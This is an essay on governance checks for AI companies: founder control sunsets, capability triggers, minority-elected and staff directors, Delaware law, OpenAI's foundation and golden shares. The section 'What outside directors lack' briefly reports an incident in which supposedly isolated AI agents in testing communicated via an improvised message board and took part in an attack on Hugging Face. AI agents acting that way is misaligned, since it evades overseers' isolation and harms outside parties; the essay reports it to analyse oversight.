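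They measured value by Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. At the end of the year in which they listed, the dual-class companies averaged 3.20 and their matches 2.81, a premium of about 14%. The premium then disappeared, and after seven to nine years the dual-class companies had a lower Q than their matches. The gap eventually settled at about 0.2. Only about a fifth of the dual-class companies moved to a single class within ten years.

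These results fit Bebchuk and Kastiel's account, but Cremers and colleagues point out another possible explanation. Investors may be so keen on some companies that the founders can demand extra votes, and that enthusiasm would have faded whatever the voting rules. The results also depend on how companies are compared, since without matching, the average dual-class company was worth less than the average single-class one from the start.

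Share price reactions to announced changes in voting rules provide another kind of evidence. *Sticking around Too Long?* (Kim and Michaely, 2019) uses data on 920 dual-class companies from 1971 to 2015. When a company that had been public for at least 12 years announced a move to one vote per share, its shares rose 4.4% more than expected. Younger companies' shares showed no significant reaction. This is probably the best evidence that founder control costs shareholders more as a company ages, although companies that choose to give it up may be those with the most to gain.

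These studies, like the case for founder control, are only about what shareholders gain and lose, and an AGI dictatorship might be very profitable for shareholders. A sunset could be a good idea for an AI company even if it lowered the share price, and a rise in the price would be little evidence that the sunset had made the company safer.

### Objections to a fixed date

Fisch and Solomon think a date chosen at listing is a poor guide to when founder control should end, though they don't object to ending it. They found no sign that companies choose the length to suit the founder or the business, and the most common limits are ten and seven years. A founder with a bad plan can do a lot of damage in seven years, but Google had been public for 14 years when they wrote, and its founders still seemed to be creating value.

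Critics of sunsets warn that founders may behave worse as the date approaches. A founder who will lose control next year has less reason to put effort into the company and more reason to use that control for personal gain, perhaps by sending business to another company they own or selling their shares at a premium. Supporters of sunsets answer that the other shareholders could vote to keep a good founder in control. But those shareholders aren't neutral, because they gain power by voting no. The case for founder control also assumes that investors can't judge the founder's plan very well, and it isn't clear why they would judge it better seven years later.

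Fisch and Solomon prefer triggers tied to events, such as a large fall in the founder's stake. Passador (2025), in *How Sunset Clauses Can Soften the Negative Effects of Tenure-Based Shareholder Voting*, also favours ownership triggers, because control then fades along with the holder's economic stake. Kim and Michaely reached the opposite conclusion. About two-thirds of the dual-class companies they studied had some kind of sunset, but only 6.4% of companies had a time limit, and they consider the other sunsets ineffective. Most sunsets depended on insiders selling or transferring their shares, so insiders could avoid the trigger by keeping them.

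That goes slightly too far. A founder who has to keep 15% of the company to stay in control will lose 15% of any value they destroy, and this does restrain bad business decisions. But it does little to stop a founder who is willing to accept that loss, or whose decisions harm people outside the company while making its shares more valuable.

### A deadline for AGI

Dates are harder to choose for AI companies because the decisive years may come before control expires. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk that there might be enough computing power in as little as four years for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", and that finding the right algorithm would take two to four years more. By that estimate, AGI could arrive between 2023 and 2025. A limit of two to three years would have ended Musk's control by late 2020, before that period began. A seven-year limit would have let him keep control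 until 2024, in the middle of it.

A company that listed in 2026 with a seven-year sunset would leave its founder in control until 2033. If AI can do most of the work of the company's researchers by 2030, the staff will have lost much of their leverage three years before other shareholders gain any.

A fixed end date could also make the founder rush. A founder who will lose control in 2033 and wants to decide how the company uses AGI has a reason to build it by 2032, even if that means cutting safety tests short. The founder could also take steps that the next board can't reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. Fisch and Solomon describe the same problem, but much more is at stake here than a favourable deal between two companies.

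When founder control ends and all shares carry equal votes, it becomes easier for someone else to buy a majority. Berger and colleagues mention an AI company that might want to develop a technology without putting its power up for sale to the highest bidder. A sunset that let a richer controller buy the votes the founder lost would not have satisfied Brockman and Sutskever. A rule for an AI company should therefore limit each shareholder's holdings after the sunset, for instance to 15% of the votes.

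### Triggers based on what AI can do

A company could instead tie the end of control to the event that makes control dangerous. For example, its charter might end the founder's extra votes when the company's AI can do the work of nine in ten of its researchers. The founder would then lose control sooner if AI advanced faster.

Berger and colleagues come close to this idea when they suggest that a charter could list the conditions for extending a sunset, including "the development of certain technology". They were thinking of a founder who keeps control for longer by achieving something. Brockman and Sutskever would have wanted such a development to end control instead of extending it, since they thought one person's control would become more dangerous as the company approached AGI.

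If a founder's control ends when an AI system reaches a given level, somebody has to judge whether it has, which isn't necessary with a fixed date. The founder's directors would have a strong reason to say that it hasn't. Outside assessors would need access to the company's best models, including unreleased ones, and the founder controls that access. The company could keep its strongest model out of the tests, leave it unfinished, or hold the measured score just below the threshold for as long as that suited the founder. The other shareholders would have the opposite bias, because they would gain votes if the assessors decided that the threshold had been reached.

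Suppose an AI company lists in January 2027 and its founder owns 20% of the shares, with ten votes each. The company issues enough new one-vote shares to increase the total number of shares by 7% a year, and the founder neither buys nor sells. The company is considering three sunsets: a date in January 2034, a fall in the founder's stake below 10%, and AI that can do the work of nine in ten researchers.

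The founder's stake would fall to 12.5% by January 2034 and to 10% in early 2037. With ten-vote shares, the founder would lose the voting majority anyway at 9.1%, in the second half of 2038. A 10% threshold would therefore end majority control only about a year and a half sooner than ordinary dilution, but it would cut the founder's votes from 53% to 10% at once. A company that wanted control to end earlier would need a higher threshold.

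| What happens | Date: January 2034 | Stake below 10% | Capability trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches the level in 2031 | Control ends three years late | Control ends six years late | Control ends in 2031, if the assessors have access and agree |
| AI reaches the level in 2040 | Control ends six years early | Control ends three years early | Control ends in 2040 |
| The company keeps granting the founder shares | No effect | Control may never end | No effect |
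| The company hides its best model | No effect | No effect | Control may never end |

A fixed end date is the hardest to manipulate, provided the founder can't win a vote to extend it. A trigger based on AI capability has the best timing, but only if the company cooperates. An ownership threshold works worst for an AI company because it depends on how many shares the company issues, which has no particular connection to how powerful its AI is.

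The company could end the founder's control in 2034 or when AI reaches the specified level, whichever comes first. If AI reached that level in 2040, the founder would lose control six years early, which is a real drawback for anyone who believes in the founder's plan. If AI reached it in 2031 and the company hid this, the founder would keep control for three extra years rather than indefinitely.

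The company could also reverse the burden of proof. From 2029, the founder's extra votes would lapse every January unless outside assessors certified that the company's AI was still below the level. Hiding a model would then be riskier, because assessors could refuse to certify if they weren't shown everything they asked for. The founder would want the assessors to have enough access to reach a decision, but would also have even more reason to want to choose them.

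## Directors the controlling shareholder does not choose

A founder who can choose the assessors will probably choose friendly ones, and a controlling shareholder is similarly tempted to choose friendly directors. Independent directors are supposed to help with this, but stock exchanges judge independence by a director's ties to the company and the people who run it, not by who chose the director or can remove them.

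Suppose a controlling shareholder appoints a retired judge she has never met. The judge is independent, but she can replace him as soon as he votes against her. Now suppose pension funds elect one of her former business partners to another seat, and only they can remove him. He might fail the stock exchange's independence test, but he can oppose her and stay on the board.

### Who elects the independent directors

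Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017), in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, argue that having no ties to the controller isn't enough to make directors independent while the controller decides who gets and keeps a seat. Suppose a director earns $300,000 a year and could serve five more years. If opposing the controller on one deal brings a 40% chance of losing the seat immediately, opposing it costs the director an average of $600,000 in pay. Approving the deal puts no income at risk, because the shareholders who lose from it can't vote the director out.

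Bebchuk and Hamdani accept that professionalism, integrity and legal duties influence directors, as well as the wish to keep their seats, but point out that company law wouldn't need many of its other rules if these were enough. They also note that chief executives of companies without a controlling shareholder used to have a lot of informal influence over who joined the board, and that reformers reduced it because they thought it made directors too compliant. A controlling shareholder has far more influence than those chief executives had.

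Bebchuk and Hamdani propose giving public investors, meaning every shareholder except the controller, a say over a few board seats. At a minimum, these investors could veto a director's appointment, re-election and removal. A veto over removal would stop the controller from dismissing a director mid-term. But if re-election needed both sides' consent, the director would still have to please the controller every few years. They therefore see good reasons to go further and let public investors alone decide on re-election and removal.

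They give the example of Google, which in 2012 adopted a plan to issue non-voting shares to raise money without weakening its founders' control. A committee of independent directors negotiated and approved the terms. If the other shareholders had been able to elect or veto two of the directors, those two would have had more reason to resist, and investors would have learned more from their approval.

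These directors would have a special role only in conflicted decisions, where the controller's interests differ substantially from those of other investors. Bebchuk and Hamdani give this answer to critics who fear that the directors would stop the controller from running the company. Critics also worry that the board would become less cohesive, that investors wouldn't bother to vote, or that some would use their seats for their own ends.

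The directors' narrow role makes the proposal much less useful against the danger that Brockman and Sutskever had in mind. Closing a safety team or keeping the best model for a few people would be a matter of strategy, which the proposal leaves to the controller. Public investors might also approve of such decisions if they made money from them. A check on power over AGI needs directors with a wider role, and probably someone other than investors to choose them.

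### Italy, Israel and Britain

Bebchuk and Hamdani point to four places that have given other shareholders some say over directors.

| Place | What the other shareholders can do | What the controller can still do |
|---|---|---|
| American Stock Exchange, for some dual-class companies | Elect a quarter of the board | Elect the other three-quarters |
| Italy | Elect at least one director from their own list | Elect most of the board |
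| Israel | Veto candidates for at least two outside seats, and re-elect those directors over the controller's objection | Block a candidate's first appointment |
| Britain, under rules from 2014 | Reject an independent director in a separate vote | Win a second vote of all shareholders about three months later |

Israel's rule comes closest to Bebchuk and Hamdani's proposal because they helped with the reforms there. An Israeli director who has angered the controller can still win another term. An Italian minority director can't outvote the rest of the board, but sees its papers and can record an objection. The British rule only delays a determined controller.

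There is more evidence about independent directors in general than about directors whom minority shareholders elect. Bebchuk and Hamdani cite studies of reforms in Korea, Taiwan, India and China which suggest that adding independent directors to controlled companies can raise the share price. A study summarised on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) found that letting controlled companies opt out of board reforms harms investors. For the United States, however, *Independent Directors as a Handy Political Tool* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2013) described as inconclusive at best the evidence that independent boards improve performance or reduce wrongdoing. These findings can all be true, because most large American companies have no controlling shareholder and their directors mainly supervise managers.

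The best Israeli evidence concerns votes on pay. From 2011, the other shareholders could veto what a company paid its controller or the controller's relatives. Fried, Kamar and Yafeh (2020), in *The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Pay Tunneling*, found that the veto reduced this pay, and that some controllers and relatives quit or worked for nothing when shareholders would probably have refused to approve their pay.

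### Deals between a company and its controller

Suppose a controlling shareholder owns 46% of a listed company and all of a private company worth 60. The listed company buys the private one for 100 in cash, which is 40 too much. The controller gains 40 as the seller and loses 18.4 as a shareholder in the buyer. The net gain of 21.6 comes from the other shareholders.

Companies can use two safeguards in a deal with their controlling shareholder. The first is a special committee of independent directors, which hires its own bankers and lawyers, can study the accounts and bargain over the price, and can refuse the deal. However, the controller may have chosen the committee's members. The second is a vote in which only the other shareholders' votes count. The controller can't replace these shareholders, but they can only accept or reject the deal they are offered.

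Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, encourages these safeguards through its courts' review of deals. Courts normally defer to directors' business decisions, but if a controller is on both sides of a deal, they may require the defendants to prove entire fairness, meaning that both the process and the price were fair. Under a 1994 ruling, either safeguard moved the burden of proof to the shareholder who was suing. In 2014, in a case about M&F Worldwide, the Delaware Supreme Court held that using both could restore the usual deference. Under this standard, known as the MFW rule, the controller has to accept both conditions before bargaining starts, so that nobody can trade one away for a better price. The Trade Desk met the standard in 2022.

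The MFW case concerned a controller buying out the other shareholders. In a 2024 case about Match Group, the court required both safeguards for other conflicted deals with controllers too. The Delaware legislature reversed this in March 2025 with SB 21. One safeguard is now enough unless the controller is taking the company private, as Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments* explains. Under SB 21, someone with less than a third of the votes also isn't a controlling shareholder unless they have the right to choose most of the board.

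The statute also applied to past deals, except those already in court by 17 February 2025. A Clearway Energy shareholder challenging the company's $117 million purchase of assets from its controller argued that the statute was unconstitutional because it weakened the court's powers and eliminated existing claims, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026. A controller who follows the statute is now protected from both damages and an order undoing the deal, according to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026).

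Supporters of SB 21 wanted predictability. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) described the years before the law as a period of uncertainty. A controller may give up a deal that would benefit everyone if a lawsuit is certain to follow. Bebchuk and Kastiel argued against the law on the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance. They said that in deals other than buyouts, a controller needs only the approval of two independent directors "selected by the controller with this purpose in mind". The other shareholders get no vote, and courts can seldom review the result.

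Bebchuk and Hamdani had proposed nearly the opposite in 2017. They wanted Delaware's courts to defer substantially to a deal only if directors accountable to public investors had approved it. Under SB 21, the committee's approval can replace the shareholder vote, so the choice of its members matters more than before. SB 21 does not bind SpaceX, which is a Texas corporation.

### Musk's pay at Tesla

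In 2018 Tesla granted Musk options to buy up to 12% of its shares, in 12 equal instalments. He would earn each instalment when Tesla met one target for its market value and another for its business. The board approved the plan, and so did a majority of the shareholders who had no stake in it. Tesla had met all the targets by early 2023, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk’s 2018 Pay Package* (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2025).

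A shareholder had meanwhile sued over Musk's pay plan. In January 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled that Musk controlled Tesla, although he held only about 22% of its shares when the board approved the plan. She found that he had failed to prove the plan, worth about $56 billion, was fair, and she cancelled it.

Her opinion describes in detail a board too close to its leader. The chairman of the compensation committee had known Musk for 15 years. Another member, Antonio Gracias, who is also a SpaceX director, had done business with Musk for about two decades and regularly went on holiday with his family. Tesla's general counsel, who worked on the plan for the company, had been Musk's divorce lawyer. The shareholder vote didn't save the plan either, because Tesla had told shareholders that these directors were independent.

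Musk's side responded, reasonably, that he would have earned nothing if Tesla had missed its targets, that the shareholders who approved the plan became much richer, and that they voted for it again in June 2024. McCormick ruled that December that a vote after the trial could not change its result.

On 19 December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's options. The justices had "varying views" (Morris James, 2026) on whether he had done anything wrong, but agreed that cancelling the plan was the wrong remedy. The shareholder who had sued received $1 in damages (Bell, Kristy and Grasso, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission*). The court didn't decide whether Musk had controlled Tesla or whether the pay was fair (Gibson Dunn, *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award*, 2025).

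The appeal therefore did not overturn McCormick's findings about the directors, but Musk lost no pay because of them. If a Delaware company granted similar pay today to a chief executive with 22% of the votes, SB 21 would probably prevent a court from treating that person as a controlling shareholder.

### OpenAI's foundation

At OpenAI the controlling shareholder is a charity. When the company restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of a new public benefit corporation, less than Microsoft's 27%. But only the foundation holds Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them.

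Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the original plan. If the foundation voted its 26% of the shares against a removal, the other shareholders would need about nine-tenths of the remaining shares. The foundation would also choose the replacements.

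OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, not to object to the restructuring. They used this to obtain a number of conditions. The most important ones in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) are:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
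- The foundation's safety and security committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors get.
- Within a year, at least one more of the foundation's directors must stay off the company's board.
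- Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a loss of its power to appoint directors.

Delaware News (2025) lists similar commitments made to Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings. Formally, then, no one person controls the company, and the body that chooses its directors has a duty to the public.

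However, nearly the same people sit on both boards. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, are also directors of the company. OpenAI's *Our structure* says this avoids "fragmented governance", and it does mean that the foundation's directors know what the company is doing, but it also means that they mostly supervise themselves. If the foundation decides by simple majority, it needs six votes to replace the company's directors, so the two who sit only on the foundation's board would have to persuade four of the other nine to remove themselves or their colleagues.

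The company's board would also find it hard to dismiss Altman. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) describes court papers from Musk's expert witness, according to which his dismissal has required the votes of two-thirds of the non-employee directors since October 2025. With eight such directors, six would have to agree, so any three could keep him in his job. The nonprofit foundation could presumably get round the rule by replacing directors, but Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) had already judged that Altman controlled the nonprofit's board much more tightly than in 2023.

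Three people have joined the foundation's board since the restructuring. Two of them, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, run banks. They joined both boards in July 2026, as OpenAI prepared for a possible stock market listing in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both banks are OpenAI customers, and OpenAI profiles them on its website.

The third is Paul Christiano, who until 2021 led OpenAI's research on making AI do what people intend. He joined the foundation's board and its safety committee on 9 September and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment met the condition for a second separate director about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the foundation's first year.

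Christiano is clearly independent of management. On the day he joined, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. In November he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%. He said of AI laboratories' work on algorithms that "they should stop that right now", as quoted in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). An ordinary company would be unlikely to appoint such a director. But he has only one vote in 11 at the foundation and none at the company.

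The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). This is some evidence against a critic's claim in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", but it would be stronger if outsiders knew how long the delays lasted and what they cost the company. A halt that let a rival take the lead would be the real test of the committee's power, since a company can easily accept a delay of a few days.

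The foundation will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this could give the foundation a reason to prefer speed when the public would benefit from caution. It has also asked OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's powers will survive a stock market listing. The agreement with California says those powers last as long as the foundation keeps its Class N shares, which only the foundation's board can decide to give up.

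### What outside directors lack

Directors who have the right to refuse may not know that there is anything to object to. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began with models that OpenAI was still testing, so a power to stop releases would not have been enough. AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had been using an improvised message board since May. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a test but decided they did not need to stop it. OpenAI recognised its models' part in the attack only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. Outsiders don't know whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier signs.

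Part-time directors also have little time to investigate for themselves. During the incident, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At one minute per item, a committee of five people who each read for ten hours a week would need about 23 weeks to finish. No director should read them all, but somebody who works for the directors has to decide which ones matter.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff for this. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The foundation could get staff quite easily, because the company has to provide the people and resources the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. Staff on loan from the company would still have careers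 there to protect, so the foundation would do better to hire some of its own.

A leader with a personal interest in a decision may also be the directors' main source of information about it. Shivon Zilis testified that while she was on OpenAI's board, it considered a large energy deal with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had financial interests. They disclosed those interests and did not vote, according to a report of her testimony by Local News Matters (2026). Zilis found the proposal "super out of left field" because Helion had not yet shown that it could produce fusion power at scale. Although Altman and Brockman followed the usual conflict-of-interest rules, the directors who voted would still have depended on managers who worked for Altman to explain why OpenAI needed the deal.

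Finally, directors need people who will carry out their decisions. The directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 did not owe their seats to a controlling shareholder and had the legal power to act, but the staff and Microsoft supported him. A board in that position needs allies before it acts. It could get its main funders to agree not to finance a walkout, keep a candidate ready to take over, and prepare an explanation to give staff on the first day, though these preparations are hard to keep from the chief executive.

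The attorneys general could help with some of this. They can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review a change of control or mission, and they can sue if the foundation breaks its agreement. Neither attorney general depends on Altman for information or a job. But they are elected officials with many other duties, and a lawsuit would probably take longer than an AI company needs to train and release a model.

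### Directors elected by staff

If outside directors lack information and staff support, an obvious remedy is to let staff elect some of the board. These directors would hear about problems from colleagues and could explain the board's decisions to them. A staff seat also lasts longer than a threat to resign, because staff can elect a replacement when the holder leaves. Brockman and Sutskever wanted a protection that would survive their departures, which a staff seat would partly provide.

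Germany has the longest experience with directors whom the controlling shareholder does not choose. Large companies there have a supervisory board that appoints and oversees the executives. Staff elect a third of its members in companies with more than 500 employees and half in those with more than 2,000, but the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who breaks ties.

Companies with staff directors differ in many ways from those without, so a simple comparison would be misleading. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) instead uses a German reform of August 1994. Until then, even small stock corporations generally had to give staff a third of the board seats. The reform ended this requirement for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but older ones had to keep their staff directors. The paper compares corporations founded shortly before the reform with those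 founded shortly after it. To allow for other differences between older and younger firms, it also uses companies of another legal type, which the reform did not affect.

The corporations with staff directors had more capital, both in total and per worker. Many economists would have expected owners to invest less when staff had more power, for fear that staff would demand a larger share of the returns. These corporations also outsourced less and employed somewhat more skilled people. There was no clear effect on profits, and staff did not earn more than similar workers elsewhere.

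This is good evidence that staff directors do a company little harm. It is also a sign that they have limited power to restrain an owner, since a group that could force decisions through would probably have raised its own pay. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining suggest that the seats may have helped by improving communication between owners and staff. The companies were small, and none of them had to decide who would control AGI.

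Staff at an AI company might not always use their board seats to push for caution. In 2023, OpenAI's staff would almost certainly have elected directors who supported Altman. Employees with millions of dollars of shares may vote much as investors do. A controlling shareholder also influences who can vote, because the company decides whom to hire and dismiss.

Staff directors would need protection against dismissal from their ordinary jobs, or they would depend on the leader even more than outside directors do. They would also need enough seats to affect the outcome of votes. On a board of nine, where the controller chooses five directors and staff elect three, the staff's directors can ask questions, read board papers and warn their colleagues, but they can't stop a decision that all five of the controller's directors support unless the company's rules require their consent.

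## Vetoes and override rules

A veto is a right to block a decision without the right to make a different one. Three staff directors on a board of nine would have a veto if the company's rules required their consent to a decision. An override rule lets other people reverse a decision the controller has already made. Either can restrain a shareholder who has most of the votes, provided those votes aren't enough to abolish it.

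### The main forms of veto

| Form | Who holds it | What it usually blocks | How the holder enforces it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' consent right | Early investors with preferred shares | A sale of the company, or new shares that rank above theirs | By asking a court to stop the company | The investors agree, or their shares become ordinary ones |
| Class vote | The holders of one class of shares | Charter changes that harm the class | The change has no legal effect without their vote | The class votes to give it up |
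| Supermajority rule | Any group large enough to keep the vote below the threshold | Mergers, charter changes or the removal of directors | The decision has no legal effect below the threshold | A vote that meets the threshold |
| Prior-approval contract | A shareholder who signed it, or someone it names | Whatever the contract lists | By suing for breach | It expires, or the signatories cancel it |
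| Government special share | A government or a named official | Closures, relocations or sales that affect national security | Through the charter and the state's other powers | The government agrees to give it up |

Investors in a start-up usually buy preferred shares, which pay out before ordinary shares if someone buys the company. The terms often list decisions that need the investors' consent, so a fund with 10% of the votes can block a sale that a founder with 60% wants. But preferred shares normally turn into ordinary ones when the company goes public, which ends the consent rights. So investors, like staff, tend to lose their check as the company succeeds.

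A class vote may let holders of one-vote shares block a charter change that would take away their rights, but not the release of a dangerous model. It also provides no check if the controller owns most of the class.

The strength of a supermajority rule depends on whose votes count. Musk, with about 82% of the votes at SpaceX, could meet a two-thirds threshold alone. Zuckerberg, with 61% at Meta, would need only about one in seven of the other votes. Delaware's takeover law addresses this problem by excluding the large shareholder's votes. Delaware Code's *Business combinations with interested stockholders* (2022) bars a company from merging with a large shareholder for three years after that shareholder crosses the ownership threshold, with some exceptions. One is for a shareholder who reached 85% of the voting shares in the transaction that crossed the threshold. Another allows the merger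 if it has the approval of the board and two-thirds of the votes held by other shareholders.

A supermajority rule can also protect a controller. A controller with 34% of the votes can block any change that needs a two-thirds majority, including one that would end their own privileges.

### Moelis and the law that followed

A company can also promise by contract not to do certain things without someone's permission. The day before his investment bank, Moelis & Company, began trading publicly in 2014, Ken Moelis signed an agreement that required the board to get his written consent for 18 categories of action, according to the opinion published by Delaware Courts. These included borrowing money, issuing shares, paying dividends and dissolving the company, as Troutman Pepper's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Common Governance Rights in Stockholder Agreement* (2024) explained.

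A pension fund that owned shares sued, and in February 2024 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster struck down the consent requirements. Delaware law gives the board the job of managing a company, and he found that the contract had handed too much of that job to Moelis. He accepted that the same terms would have been valid in the company's charter, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026). The difference matters somewhat in practice because a board can sign a contract without the shareholder vote that a charter change requires.

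Many companies had similar agreements, and their lawyers objected loudly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The “Section 122 Revolution” and What to Do About It* calls the criticism remarkably swift. The Delaware legislature responded by enacting section 122(18), which took effect on 1 August 2024, less than six months after the ruling, according to Jenner & Block's *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations*.

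The text in Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lets a company sign a contract with a current or future shareholder in which it:

- agrees not to take particular actions,
- agrees to get the consent of particular people or bodies first, or
- promises that it or someone else will act, or refrain from acting, in a particular way.

The board sets the minimum the company must receive in return. A term is unenforceable if it conflicts with the charter or if Delaware law would forbid it in the charter. The statute also covers older contracts, but not lawsuits that were already pending or finished, as Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* explains.

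The Moelis case was already pending, so it continued under the old law. According to *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026), the court reversed Laster on 20 January 2026 because the pension fund had sued too late, nine years after the agreement. The justices reasoned that the company could legally have put the same terms in its charter, so the contract was at worst voidable, meaning valid unless someone challenged it in time. They didn't decide whether the terms had broken the old law. The statute has largely settled that question for new contracts, which can bind a Delaware board.

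Founders have so far been the obvious beneficiaries of contractual vetoes. In another 2024 case, involving the insurance group BRP, the founder wanted to sell most of his shares and still control the business. His contract required his approval for a long list of actions while he and his affiliates held at least 10% of the shares, according to the Delaware court's opinion. A founder could use such a contract to avoid a sunset. If the charter ends the founder's extra votes in 2033 but doesn't cover contracts, a friendly board could sign one in 2032 that gives the founder a veto over every important decision. A well-drafted sunset should therefore end contractual vetoes as well.

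The same statute could help people who want to restrain a founder. Suppose a trust for staff owns some shares in an AI company, and the company agrees not to publish its models' weights without the trust's consent. Directors the controller appoints later couldn't cancel that agreement by themselves. The statute's wording also seems to allow a contract with a shareholder that requires the consent of an outside body, such as a panel of safety researchers.

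The trust would still have to enforce its right. Under section 122(18), the remedies for a breach are those of ordinary contract law. If the company published the weights anyway, the trust might recover almost nothing because it might have lost no money. It would need a court order before the release, and so it would need notice. The contract should therefore set a notice period and entitle the trust to ask for such an order.

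Under the Delaware Code's *Agreements restricting discretion of directors* (2023), shareholders in a close corporation, which has few shareholders, can restrict the directors by agreement, but they then take on the liability the directors would otherwise have had. Section 122(18) has no similar provision, so the holder of a contractual veto may gain much of a director's power with less of the responsibility.

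### The government's share in U.S. Steel

When Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, President Trump made his approval conditional on a golden share, a special share that gives a government a veto over certain decisions. *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) reports that Britain, Brazil and China have long used golden shares, but that the American one covers unusually broad operational decisions.

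According to Cravath, the government receives no payments from its share in U.S. Steel and reportedly can't sell or transfer it. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the share perpetual. U.S. Steel needs the government's consent to move its headquarters, reduce its promised investment, or close or idle plants, among other things. The government can also appoint one independent director, according to Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*. The national security agreement behind these terms isn't public.

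The charter requires the consent of Donald J. Trump, by name, or of someone he designates, while he is president. Under any other president, the Treasury and Commerce departments hold the power to consent. Spotlight PA (2025) reported that the White House said the share belonged to whoever was president, but that is hard to reconcile with the charter's wording.

The government first threatened to use the veto within three months. In September 2025, U.S. Steel told 800 workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that operations would stop in November, though it planned to keep paying them. When Lutnick learned of the plan, he phoned the chief executive and said that he wouldn't allow it and that Trump would use the golden share. The company reversed its decision within days. The White House confirmed that it had blocked the closure by threatening to use the share, according to Transport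 Topics (2025).

Nippon Steel owned all of U.S. Steel, so no other shareholder could have outvoted it, but the government still changed its decision by using a single share with no economic value. The government got that share by asking for it when Nippon needed its approval. Brockman and Sutskever were in a similar position to the government's in 2017, when Musk needed their agreement to create the company he wanted.

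### Proposals for AI companies

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that it was unclear whether officials would seek a golden share in AI companies. The best-known proposals for government ownership of AI companies differ somewhat from a golden share.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on 18 June 2026 that would give the public half of the largest AI companies. Companies with annual sales above $200 million would pay a one-time tax in shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), which described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The government would use its votes and an equal share of board seats to block harmful decisions, according to *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from Sanders's office. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* puts an independent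 commission in charge of managing the shares.

A party with half the votes and half the board seats can veto everything, because neither side can pass anything without the other. But half the shares may carry less than half the votes. If SpaceX doubled its share count by issuing new one-vote shares to the government, the government would own half the company but hold about 17% of the votes, while Musk would still hold about 68%.

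Altman reportedly suggested giving the government a much smaller stake, 5% of OpenAI, if rivals such as Google, Anthropic and Meta gave it the same, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Ordinary shares on that scale would bring the government money, which it does not get from U.S. Steel, but not a veto like the one it has there.

Critics have attacked both proposals. *The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that governments with even a minority stake put politics ahead of business. In 2015 the French state spent about $1.3 billion to raise its holding in the carmaker Renault from 15% to almost 20%, and used its votes to defeat a resolution for one vote per share. It then benefited from a law that gave long-term shareholders double votes. R Street calls this a golden share, but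 the state used ordinary shares, and outsiders could see what it had bought. R Street's stronger argument is specific to AI. People increasingly rely on models to form their beliefs, so an official who could block a release could also pressure the company over its models' answers.

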